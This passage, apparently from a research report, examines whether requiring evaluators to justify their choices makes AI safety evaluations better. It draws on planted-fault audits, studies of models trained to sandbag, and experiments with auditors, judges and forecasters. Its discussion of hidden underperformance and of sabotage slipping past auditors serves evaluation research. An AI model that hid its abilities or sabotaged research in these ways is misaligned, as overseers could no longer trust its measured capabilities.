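The list of planted faults also has to stay secret. For *CrossAudit* (2026), researchers planted 43 defects in 20 pieces of work, added 10 clean pieces, and described the trial as sealed. They withdrew that description after an audit, partly because anyone could have worked out the list from their public code. In a real evaluation, someone must also remove the planted faults before the result influences a release.

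In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing AI evaluators this way. They gave 25 auditors a mixture of honest and deliberately flawed AI safety experiments, with up to 90 minutes for each. Across 104 audits, the auditors fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they encountered, and they did not distinguish flawed experiments from honest ones significantly better than chance. But all the auditors had to justify their ratings in writing, so the study can't show whether doing so helped. The flaws were also designed to escape notice, unlike most mistakes.

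A different experiment would test whether reviewers find more faults when they can read the evaluator's reasons. It could copy the design of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), in which researchers randomly divided eight people into two groups and gave them an hour to find errors in a paper with 36 planted ones. Only one group had an AI audit tool. The new experiment would replace the tool with the evaluator's written reasons. It would also need far more than four people per group, because one unusually good reviewer could decide the result in groups that small.

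### Models whose ability is known

Researchers can also train a model to hide an ability they know it has, and then ask evaluators to measure that ability. The closer the estimate is to the truth, the better the evaluation. If the model can pass 40% of the network tasks, a team that reports 38% has elicited its ability well, but a team that reports 15% has not, even if it gives excellent reasons for its choice of harness. This method is especially useful for catching weak elicitation, because a harness can be weak without containing any error that a reviewer could find in the code.

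In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to work out which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. The study couldn't estimate a detection rate, because the team couldn't repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, but only when researchers already knew which models to suspect. Ten models would also be too few for a precise estimate. If a team classified eight correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 44% to 97%.

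Models that researchers train to hide an ability may hide it differently from models that learned to do so on their own. The researchers may also underestimate the true ability, because someone with better tools might get 50% from a model that the researchers believe can manage 40%.

A researcher could run an easier version of this test on old models. Evaluators sometimes get much better performance from a model than its developer did, as METR did with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The researcher could compare developers' original scores with the best later scores on the same tests, and check whether the gap is smaller where the developer had justified its elicitation choices in writing. Later evaluators have better tools, so the researcher should compare models of about the same age.

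### Two teams, one model

If two teams independently test the same model and get different results, either a choice or mistake affected the results or the difference was due to chance. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B and documented their settings. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the three institutes then shared code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how they extracted the model's answers and how much they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

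The evaluation clearly improved, and documentation was part of the process. But the institutes had documented what they chose, and they found the cause by comparing code and transcripts. They might have found it just as quickly without written reasons.

The institutes also got 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 on a reading test, but they had deliberately used different prompts for it. The American institute had spent extra time on its own and got the highest score. Each approach is defensible for some purpose, so the gap shows how much evaluators' discretion can affect a score, not that anyone made a mistake.

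Agreement rates can also overstate how well evaluators agree, because some agreement happens by chance. If two teams each independently called a random 90% of models safe, they would agree on 82% of models on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they instead agree on 90%, they have achieved 8 of the 18 percentage points available beyond chance, or 44%. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The papers weren't a random sample, so the share may differ in the field as a whole.

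Teams can also agree on a wrong answer. Caban cites a finding that agents which did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. Two careful teams using that benchmark would both be wrong about those agents while agreeing almost perfectly.

Agreement between teams is informative only if they make their own choices. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Singapore ran most of the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other members followed its guidance when they checked the results. This arrangement suited the exercise's aim of improving methods, but it can't show whether nine independent teams would have reached the same conclusion.

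Fully independent checks of leading models are rare because outsiders lack the materials to do them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims about Claude Mythos Preview, even though the British institute had evaluated the model. Developers' policies don't always provide for such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 10% on third-party replication because its policy mentioned outside evaluators but not repeating its evaluations.

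To test the effect of written justification, a researcher could ask ten teams to justify their choices and another ten only to describe theirs, then compare how much results vary within each group. The teams shouldn't read each other's justifications during the study, or they may all adopt the most persuasively argued choice rather than the most accurate one.

### How unusual the choice was

A multiverse analysis can also show whether an evaluator's choices were unusual. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) proposes the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If an evaluator has 81 defensible combinations of choices and 3 of them give a score as low as the reported one, the m-value is 3/81, or 3.7%.

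One low m-value proves little, because 3 in 81 evaluators choosing at random would score that low. A pattern across many reports is more informative. Miao and colleagues applied their method to a study in which many research teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. They found that 13.5% of the teams' analyses were among the most extreme 5% of possible analyses, nearly three times the share expected from random choice.

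Reviewers may not notice this kind of selection. Miao and colleagues also had AI agents with opposing beliefs analyse the same data, and the agents often reached opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer still passed 86% of the 160 analyses. Human experts reviewed 40 of them and passed 78% by majority vote. The reviewers saw a summary of each final analysis but not the alternatives the agent had tried.

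In tests of dangerous capabilities, though, an unusually high score can be a sign of good work. The best elicitation should produce a score near the top of the range, while an evaluator who picks an average harness will get a typical score that understates the danger. Researchers should therefore be more suspicious of unusually low scores than of unusually high ones.

The m-value, like any multiverse result, depends on the list of options researchers choose to include. Bertran and colleagues point out that researchers can rationalise this list after seeing the results. An evaluator who wants a low score to look normal could add several weak harnesses to the list and write a good reason for each.

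### What changed while evaluators wrote their reasons

A version history can show whether writing reasons changed the evaluation. A researcher would collect dated drafts of the plan, the code and the reasons, and separate changes to the evaluation from changes to the wording. If a team starts to explain why it doesn't test movement between machines and adds such a test two days later, writing the explanation probably helped. If the team only rewrites the explanation, it has improved just the paperwork. The history should also show when the team first saw the results.

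The registered plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding* included questions that were supposed to measure sycophancy but actually tested factual recall. A later addendum added a real sycophancy test, and the study kept the original questions as a comparison. Readers can see how the evaluation improved, but the record doesn't show whether explaining the plan led to the discovery of the flaw.

Miao and colleagues studied agents that each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and logged a reason for every model. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the following rounds, and the agents then tended to report a result that suited their beliefs. Giving a reason for every model therefore didn't prevent selection. It may have reduced selection, but the study had no comparison group that worked without giving reasons.

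Version histories can mislead too. A team may settle everything in conversation and save only the finished plan. A careful team may make no changes because its first choice was good. If reviewers start to count changes as evidence of care, teams can make a few easy ones to appear careful.

### Testing the wording

Researchers can also test the reasons evaluators give. In the reversal test, they check whether the same words would defend the opposite choice. Suppose an evaluator writes, "We used a small budget to reflect realistic conditions." The sentence works just as well with "large" in place of "small", so it doesn't explain the choice. "We used a budget of $500 because the insiders in our threat model would have to pay for it themselves" is harder to reverse.

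To run the test properly, a researcher could give readers both versions of each sentence and ask which one the evaluator wrote. If readers guess right only about half the time, the reasons aren't specific to the choices. The readers must not know the field's usual practice, or they could guess the choice without using the reason.

A reason can pass this test and still be false, since anyone can invent a specific figure. A good reason can also do badly on it if the decision was close. For example, an evaluator might honestly write that either budget was acceptable and the team tossed a coin to choose.

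Another test is whether the evaluator would have accepted the same reason if the result had been different. In the study by Miao and colleagues, two of the agents found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated this as consistent evidence. The agent with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and planned to adjust for them. The objection is reasonable, but the agent might not have raised it against a result that fit its beliefs, and readers can't tell from the objection alone. To find out, a researcher would have to show similar evaluators opposite results and see whether they apply the same standard.

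Comparing an evaluator's reasons across several decisions is easier. If an evaluator justifies a small budget in March by arguing that attackers have little money, a reader can check whether the evaluator still assumes this in June, when a small budget would give an inconvenient result. Buyl and colleagues do something similar with people who judge AI answers, measuring how often those people arbitrarily choose against the stated principles.

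Similarity between reports can reveal boilerplate. A researcher could remove the model names and numbers from two reports and measure how much of the remaining text matches. But evaluators who make the same choice for the same reason should probably use similar words. Matching text is more suspicious when the choice has changed but the stated reason hasn't. If a developer writes that its harness "ensures comparability with earlier models" both before and after it replaces the harness, somebody probably copied the sentence. A developer can hide the copying by having an AI model paraphrase the sentence.

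Another option is to have experts rate evaluators' reasons without knowing who wrote them or how accurate the evaluation was. The researcher then compares the ratings with a direct measure of validity, such as the gap between a model's estimated and known ability. If evaluations with higher-rated reasons don't have smaller gaps, the experts are rewarding good writing.

Experts often disagree about quality, though. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated the quality of advice about diabetes. The reliability of one clinician's overall rating was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging three clinicians raised it to 0.53. By the standard formula, reaching 0.8 would take 11 clinicians. Unreliable ratings also make real relationships look weaker. If the true correlation between good reasons and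 accurate evaluations were 0.6, the correlation measured with one rater this unreliable would be 0.31. Safety experts may agree more than these clinicians did, but researchers should measure their agreement before relying on the ratings.

### Length, completeness and confidence

Length is a poor measure of a better evaluation because requiring written reasons makes reports longer even if nobody changes a test. Completeness is also a poor measure because a team can fill in every field of a form without fixing its test, and developers will hire people to fill in forms if regulators reward completeness.

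Readers' confidence is a worse measure, because it can rise while their judgment deteriorates. Suppose readers who don't see the written reasons trust 60% of sound evaluations and 50% of flawed ones, while readers who do see them trust 80% and 75%. The reasons have raised readers' confidence but cut the gap between their trust in sound and flawed evaluations from 10 points to 5. Researchers who only surveyed readers on whether the reasons were reassuring would count this as a success. They should plant faults in half the evaluations and check whether readers trust those less.

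### A trial with four arms

The best way to test a requirement to give reasons would be to assign it at random, so that careful evaluators don't all end up on one side of the comparison. No published trial appears to have done this with AI safety evaluators. One could have four groups, or arms:

- **No reasons:** evaluators only describe their choices.
- **Reasons after results:** they justify their choices once they have seen the scores.
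- **Reasons before results:** they justify their choices before the system shows them any scores.
- **Reasons before results, with review:** an expert also reads the reasons and can object before the test runs.

Each participant would get a nearly finished evaluation with one planted fault, choose the remaining settings, run the test and report a conclusion. The main measure would be whether they found the fault. The researchers could also use models of known ability to measure elicitation, and include some evaluations without faults to measure false alarms.

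All four groups should have the same total time, so that time spent writing leaves less for testing, as it would at work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the groups equivalent interfaces and scoring them by the same criteria, fixed in advance. The no-reasons group would therefore fill in a form of the same length, but with only descriptions. The people who score the results shouldn't see either form, because good writing could influence their scoring.

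If evaluators know from the start that they will have to explain their choices, comparing the first two arms shows whether that expectation improves the choices. The third arm shows whether the timing matters. The fourth adds a critical reader and a second person's ideas, so a better result there could come from the reviewer spotting the fault. A fifth arm, in which an expert reviews the plan without being given the reasons for it, would help separate these effects.

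Some planted faults should be errors that writing reasons might expose, such as a threshold based on the wrong human baseline. Others should be simple coding bugs. If writing reasons helps equally with both, it probably does so by making people work more slowly and carefully, not by improving how they think about their choices.

Suppose that evaluators find 60% of the faults without giving reasons, and the researchers want to be able to detect an increase to 75%. The number of evaluations needed in each arm is:

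n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

The figure 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The figure 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The middle part measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance in the two arms. The last part is the square of the improvement, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of evaluations needed.

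This assumes that every evaluation is independent. If each evaluator does five, results from the same person will be related, because some people are better at finding faults than others. The intraclass correlation measures how similar those results are. Suppose it is 0.2 and an evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a fault on average. The chance rises to 68% if we know that they found another fault, and falls to 48% if we know that they missed another. Five evaluations by one person therefore provide less information than five by different people.

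The design effect shows how many more evaluations the trial needs to make up for this. It is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, so each arm needs about 149 × 1.8, or 269. That means 54 evaluators per arm. The whole trial would need 216 evaluators and 1,080 evaluations, about ten times as many as the audits in the study by Shenoy and colleagues. Smaller improvements would need many more:

| Faults found with reasons (60% without) | Evaluations per arm if independent | Evaluations per arm with five per evaluator |
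|---|---|---|
| 75% | 149 | 269 |
| 70% | 353 | 636 |
| 65% | 1,467 | 2,639 |

These figures are for one comparison. With three comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding could be nearly 15%. Testing each at 1.67% would lower that chance to about 5% but raise the number needed per arm from 269 to about 357. The researchers could also name one comparison as the main one in advance.

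Having the same evaluators work both with and without writing down their reasons would require fewer people, but someone who has learned to list alternatives may keep doing it when nobody asks. Colleagues may also pick up the habit from each other. Assigning whole teams to one arm or the other would prevent this, but with 20 evaluations per team and the same correlation, the design effect would be 4.8 and each arm would need about 715 evaluations.

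AI agents would be much cheaper to test than people. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per analysis, so 1,080 runs at that price would cost around $1,800, although safety evaluations may cost more per run. The results would be directly relevant where AI agents carry out evaluations, but they might not apply to people, who worry about deadlines and what their colleagues think.

Even if a trial with people succeeded, the effect might not carry over to a company about to release a model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a trial supports a limited claim about a particular intervention, outcome and setting. The evaluators in this trial would have no bonus or release date that depended on the result. Requiring written reasons might help them but still produce rationalisations at a company where evaluators had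 those incentives.

### Before and after the European Code

Researchers can treat a new rule as a natural experiment by comparing evaluations from before and after it applies. Under the European rules, duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026, so researchers can make this comparison at both dates.

Suppose that 40% of signatories' evaluations used adequate elicitation before the duties applied and 65% did afterwards. The Code still may not have improved elicitation. Developers may have hired more evaluators. Better models may have made old tests too easy and forced developers to build new ones. Or developers may have used good methods all along and only started to disclose them once the duties applied.

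Lane's remedy for this kind of problem is to estimate what would have happened without the standard. One method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed. If developers that signed the Code improved by 25 points, and those that didn't improved by 20, from 35% to 55%, the estimated effect of signing is only 5 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved equally.

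That assumption is doubtful here because developers chose whether to sign, and those that expected to meet the requirements easily may have been the most likely to sign. The AI Act binds both signatories and non-signatories, so the comparison would measure the effect of signing the Code, not of the law. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a new head of safety at one of them could account for most of the difference.

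A comparison within the same company avoids some of these problems. The Code requires developers to justify their thresholds but mostly only to describe their tests. If having to give reasons improves choices, thresholds should have improved more than tests. More staff and better models would affect both, though not necessarily equally, and researchers would need a common scale to compare the improvements.

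The change in disclosure is harder to deal with, because a study that uses only published reports can't distinguish a new practice from one that a developer has just started to mention. Researchers would need the original tasks, code and transcripts from both periods, and reviewers to check them for faults without knowing which period they came from. Developers have little reason to hand over old evaluations that might embarrass them, so a regulator may have to ask for these records.

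## Does having to give reasons make professionals judge better?

Nobody has run a trial of whether written reasons help AI evaluators, but researchers have run similar experiments on auditors, judges and forecasters. Having to write down their reasons made some of these people less biased and others more likely to miss an error. Much depended on when they wrote, what the form asked for and who would read it.

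### When accountability makes people think

Psychologists treat a demand for reasons as a form of accountability, which means expecting to explain your judgments to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it, if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience cares how they reach a conclusion rather than which one they reach.

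People who have to give reasons can satisfy their audience more easily if they know what it thinks, because they can agree with it, or if they have already made the decision, because they can put their effort into defending it.

A developer's own evaluators often have to justify their choices under the wrong conditions. Suppose a manager who wants to release a model on Friday asks on Wednesday why the team used such a small budget for a test. The evaluators have already run the test and know which answer the manager would like, so they will probably defend the budget. If a specialist from a government institute had asked the same question before the first run, without hinting at a preference, the team would have had more reason to wonder whether the budget was too small.

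Professionals seem to take their audience's preferences into account. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Giving reasons can also make a judgment worse without any pressure from an audience. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only rated the jams correlated 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argue that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, then change their opinion to fit them.

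Most choices in an AI evaluation require more analysis than judging jam does, so this problem may be uncommon. But an experienced evaluator may sense from a transcript that a model is holding back before she can explain why. If the form only allows reasons she can put into words, she may talk herself out of a correct suspicion.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

Requiring written reasons is normally a kind of process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a judgment rather than for whether it was right, which is outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes how experimental psychologists have emphasised the benefits of process accountability, and it identifies blind spots in their research.

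*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) points out that most earlier experiments on accountability lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn. The tasks were also stable, and the researchers already knew the answers. Chang and colleagues instead studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

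The researchers randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both equally. Half of the reasoning score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated the written reasons without seeing the forecast. About 11 of them rated each set of reasons.

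Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The table gives the score for each group's averaged forecasts. The last column shows the probability someone would have to assign to the correct answer to a two-way question to get that score.

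| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and reasoning equally | 0.297 | 61% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 59% |

The group rewarded for good reasoning was modestly but significantly less accurate than the other two, including the group rewarded for accuracy. However, its written reasons did more to help other people improve their forecasts.

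Another group that was not held accountable for anything scored 0.411, so some accountability may be much better than none. That comparison is weaker, because the researchers recruited this group separately from the three in the table and it was not well matched to them. The tournament tested the effect of what forecasters were judged on, not the effect of writing reasons, since those judged only on accuracy could write reasons too.

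### Three ways to write an audit memo

Auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are accurate, are probably the closest match to AI evaluators. They can't check everything, the company they examine usually pays them, and they record their judgments in working papers that a senior colleague reviews. Koonce, Anderson and Marchant (1995), in *Justification of Decisions in Auditing*, found that auditors who expected a review wrote down more justifications than those who didn't. But auditors could write more justifications without planning a better audit.

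Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, studied the judgments themselves. They gave auditors a detailed case based on a real client that had suffered fraud, and asked them to judge how likely the client's control environment was to prevent fraud. The control environment is the arrangements and attitudes that keep people in a company honest, such as a board that asks questions and managers who don't override the rules.

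The auditors justified their judgments in one of three formats. A supporting memo gives the evidence for the conclusion, a balanced memo gives evidence on both sides, and a component memo divides the task into parts and lists the important positive and negative evidence for each.

This client had suffered fraud, but the auditors who wrote the component memo, which sounds the most thorough, were more confident than the other auditors that the client's controls would prevent fraud.

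Agoglia and colleagues think the component format drew attention to the company's good features, because even a company with fraud can have more good features than bad ones. For example, a control environment might have five parts, each with three reassuring facts and one worrying fact. An auditor writing a balanced memo might choose the four most important points on each side, so half of the memo is worrying. An auditor writing a component memo might list everything in each part, which gives 15 reassuring points and 5 worrying ones. Both memos are accurate, but three-quarters of the second is reassuring. This is a poor way to assess the risk of fraud, since one serious weakness can be enough to allow it.

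The memo's format also affected the auditors who reviewed the work, so a second reader can't be relied on to correct for its effect and may be swayed the same way.

Reports on AI models often go through the tests one by one, as a component memo does. In the infrastructure example, the team could write eleven careful passages about tasks the model failed and one line about the missing network task. If the effect carries over, writing the report would make the team more confident, even though the missing task matters more than several of the others combined. A form could counter this if its first field were for the strongest evidence against the conclusion, from any part of the evaluation.

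The experiment compared three memo formats only with one another, so it doesn't show whether auditors who wrote a memo judged better than auditors who wrote nothing.

### Last year's reasons

Audit firms often prefill this year's working papers with last year's risk ratings and the evidence for them, and these entries stay unless the auditor changes them. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested this practice on 111 junior auditors with an average of 14 months' experience.

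The auditors read about a client's current situation, rated 19 risk factors from 1 to 5, and documented evidence for each rating. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. All the auditors could look up last year's ratings and evidence in a separate file, but only some had papers prefilled with them. On the 14 risks that had changed, the auditors with prefilled papers were less accurate than the others at moving the rating in the right direction.

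This experiment shows how an auditor can meet a requirement to document evidence without thinking of a reason, by keeping the old rating and the old evidence that comes with it. Everyone in the experiment had to document evidence, so it doesn't show what happens without that requirement.

A general reminder doesn't seem to help. Bonner, Majors and Ritter had earlier told auditors that they couldn't rely only on information from previous audits and should be sceptical. The auditors still kept too many old ratings, even when the reminder included an example from the task.

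Bonner and Majors then tried a more specific instruction, telling auditors that the firm's leaders wanted them to get the direction of each change right and not worry about the exact number. They also explained that correctly raising a rating makes the audit more likely to catch errors, while correctly lowering one saves work. Auditors with prefilled papers who read this did about as well as those with blank papers.

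The instruction may have worked because it made last year's answer easier to change and made it seem less acceptable to the firm. Bonner and Majors found some support for both explanations but none for a third, that auditors expect to regret a mistake less if they made it by doing nothing. Their measure of regret may have been too crude to detect this.

Prefilled papers have an advantage when nothing has changed, because the old answer is still correct. An AI developer might reasonably reuse its explanation of how a scorer works from one model report to the next. It should be more careful with a claim such as "the model loses track of long tasks", which was true of the last model but may be false of this one. For claims like that, a form with an empty box for what has changed since the last model is safer.

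### Reviewers who write notes

Writing can also use up attention that a reviewer needs to find errors. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, tested experienced audit reviewers who knew the financial services industry. The reviewers judged a more junior auditor's work on an unexpected change in a client's accounts. They risked accepting the client's innocent explanation when the accounts were wrong.

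Ballou told some of the reviewers to write review notes, which list the problems in a working paper and tell the junior auditor what to do about them. Writing the notes made reviewers more likely to accept a false explanation. Other reviewers got a decision aid that helped them recall what they knew about such cases, which made them less likely to accept one. When reviewers wrote notes and also had the aid, the two effects offset each other.

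Ballou attributes this to people's limited attention. A reviewer already has to check that the paper is legible and complete, that it fits the rest of the audit, and that the client and the junior auditor are trustworthy. Writing notes adds to this load. The effects were stronger among reviewers who were already more likely to miss errors and who worried more about the cost of extra work and the state of the documents.

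This evidence comes from one doctoral thesis from thirty years ago, and review notes instruct a colleague rather than explain the reviewer's own choice. Still, a reviewer of an AI evaluation could easily have the same problem. If a form asks her to comment on forty fields, she may correct the wording of most of them and never ask whether the network was crashing. A short list of likely faults might help her more than a large comment box.

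Justification also fails to remove some biases. *Justification and Self Review* (2009) found that inexperienced auditors judged fraud risk more leniently when the client was likeable. Requiring them to justify their judgments was not enough to correct this bias.

More experienced people have a similar problem. Bloomberg BNA reported on an experiment with 119 audit managers from two of the largest accounting firms, who had an average of nine years' experience. They got the same background information and reviewed the same kind of judgment about a company's inventory. But some read that the auditor who prepared the work found the client's financial controller "extremely pleasant", while others read that the auditor found him or her arrogant and condescending. These remarks could lead to widely different recommendations.

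Embedded evaluators may get to know a developer's staff well. If an evaluator finds the head of safety charming, having to write down reasons probably won't correct for this, since the evaluator is unlikely to mention it and may not be aware of it.

### Judges who write before they decide

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they change their minds when they try to set out the argument for a decision. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested whether writing has this effect on serving judges in China.

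In the main case, a woman in a car chased three men who had just robbed her. She hit their motorcycle, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond lawful self-defense and, if so, how long her sentence should be. Half of them also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected their decisions.

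Some judges decided straight away, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait for one minute before deciding.

| Before deciding, judges | Average sentence if they knew of the bribe | Average sentence if they didn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing further | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| wrote reasons | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| waited one minute | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

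Writing reasons reduced the bribe's influence by about three-quarters. But each group had only 20 to 27 judges, and the difference between the first two gaps was only marginally significant. The effect on verdicts was even less certain. Since waiting a minute reduced the bribe's influence on sentences about as much as writing reasons did, the benefit of writing may come mostly from slowing people down.

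Liu's judges also had to say what could justify acquitting the woman and what could justify convicting her before they chose. That is quite different from an evaluator writing only in favor of the harness he has already picked. Other research also suggests that opposing reasons are important. Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) found that an arbitrary starting figure had less influence on car experts' valuations when the experts had to discuss reasons against it.

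Judges who wrote first were less confident in their decisions (64% on average) than those who decided straight away (72%). The more confident judges here were also more biased, so lower confidence was not necessarily a drawback.

Careful deliberation might weaken the influence of facts that should matter. Liu tested this with a theft case in which some judges learned that the thief had a recent conviction, which calls for a longer sentence under Chinese law. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons first.

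In another experiment, Liu directly tested the order of writing and deciding. All the judges wrote reasons in a claim for damages against a poor defendant, but some wrote before they decided and others wrote afterwards. Of the 37 who wrote first, 24 awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first. Judges under the same requirement to give reasons can therefore decide very differently depending on when they write, though the experiment doesn't show which group was right. Preregistration also relies on the timing of writing. Telling judges in a different case that outsiders would read their reasons made no clear difference, but that test included only about 50 judges.

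Judges often leave the writing to their clerks, and this seems to make their judgment worse. When Liu had judges delegate writing their reasons to somebody else, their biases became stronger. AI developers may be making the same mistake if evaluators choose the tests and then communications staff, or an AI model, write the explanation, because the evaluators skip the writing that might have helped them notice a problem.

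No one seems to have directly replicated Liu's finding that writing first reduces bias. Liu and Li (2019) did replicate the bias in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, and showed that judges can use a range of legal techniques to rationalise a biased decision. So although legal training may help judges find errors in their own reasoning, it also helps them hide those errors.

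### What the reasons leave out

Written reasons can omit what decided the case. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, had 32 American federal judges spend 55 minutes on a realistic appeal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

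A larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), found much the same. It had 299 judges from seven countries decide a similar appeal. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found the opposite omission in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In their experiment, the judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, and the cases seemed to influence their decisions significantly, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their reasons. The evidence on how much precedent matters is therefore inconsistent, but in both experiments the judges gave the reasons their legal system expected, regardless of what had influenced them.

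AI evaluators presumably have their own list of acceptable reasons, which includes "we kept the harness simple for comparability" but probably not "we had run out of money." If both are true, an evaluator can write down the one that sounds more professional and leave out the other without lying.

The experiments on judges also suggest a way to check evaluators' written reasons. In *Judges in the Lab*, computers recorded which documents each judge opened. An AI developer could keep similar logs. If an evaluator writes that she dropped a task because the transcripts showed frequent crashes, the logs should show that she opened them before dropping it.

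### Credit for writing it down

A documentation rule can change how outsiders judge professionals even if it doesn't change the work. McNellis, Sweeney and Dalton (2021), in *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality*, studied an American rule that requires auditors to document more of their work. They asked law students, as stand-ins for legal professionals, to judge an audit that had failed. The researchers varied whether the auditors had investigated evidence that contradicted their conclusion, whether they had documented this work, and whether the rules required them to document it.

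When the rules didn't require documentation, the students gave the auditors credit for doing the work, and documenting it didn't significantly increase that credit. They gave credit only for documented work when the rules required documentation. The rule therefore reduced the credit given to an auditor who investigated carefully but wrote nothing down, although the investigation was just as good.

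This experiment measured perceptions rather than performance, so it can't show whether the rule improved audits, but it does suggest how the rule could change behavior. When careful work earns no credit unless it is documented, a professional with an hour left has a strong incentive to write up the last check instead of making another one. An AI evaluator might similarly finish the model report on time but leave the last hundred transcripts unread.

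Outsiders may also pay little attention to careful wording. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on how judges decide, cites research in which expert witnesses' statements about the limitations of their findings had no measurable effect on how much weight the evidence carried. If officials read model reports in the same way, a developer could disclose that it had no test of movement between machines, and they might trust the conclusion as much as before.

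### Teams, deadlines and unknown answers

Most of these experiments had people judge a short case alone. AI evaluators usually work in teams, which could improve their judgments. Engel describes an experiment in which panels of judges made fewer errors than individual judges. Counting the members' votes was enough to get this benefit. Discussion introduced no new bias and improved the decisions members later made alone.

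If three evaluators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 78% of the time. But evaluators who share a harness, a manager and a release date will tend to make the same errors, and then the vote adds little. A developer could have each evaluator write down a conclusion and the best argument against it before the team meets. Otherwise the junior evaluators may simply agree with whoever speaks first.

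Commercial pressure makes the results on judges harder to apply to AI safety evaluators. Liu's judges gained nothing from either verdict, but a developer's evaluators may own shares in the company, and they know when it hopes to release the model. According to Engel, people randomly assigned to one side of a legal dispute can become partisan while still believing that they are impartial. An evaluator who has already sided with the developer could therefore still favor it, even if she writes her reasons before seeing any scores.

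The judges who wrote reasons spent about two minutes longer on the case than those who decided straight away. This took no time from other tasks, but evaluators who write reasons have less time for testing. The extra thought might be worth the time for the two or three choices that could change the conclusion. For a long list of minor settings, Ballou's results suggest that writing reasons might do harm.

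The hardest difference to deal with is that AI safety evaluators have no known correct answer to check their judgments against. Bonner and Majors knew which risks had changed, and Liu knew that the bribe was irrelevant. An evaluator who rules out a dangerous capability may not learn for months that she was wrong, if she ever does. This makes it difficult to hold her accountable for results, which worked best in the forecasting tournament, so her reasoning is the main thing anyone can judge.

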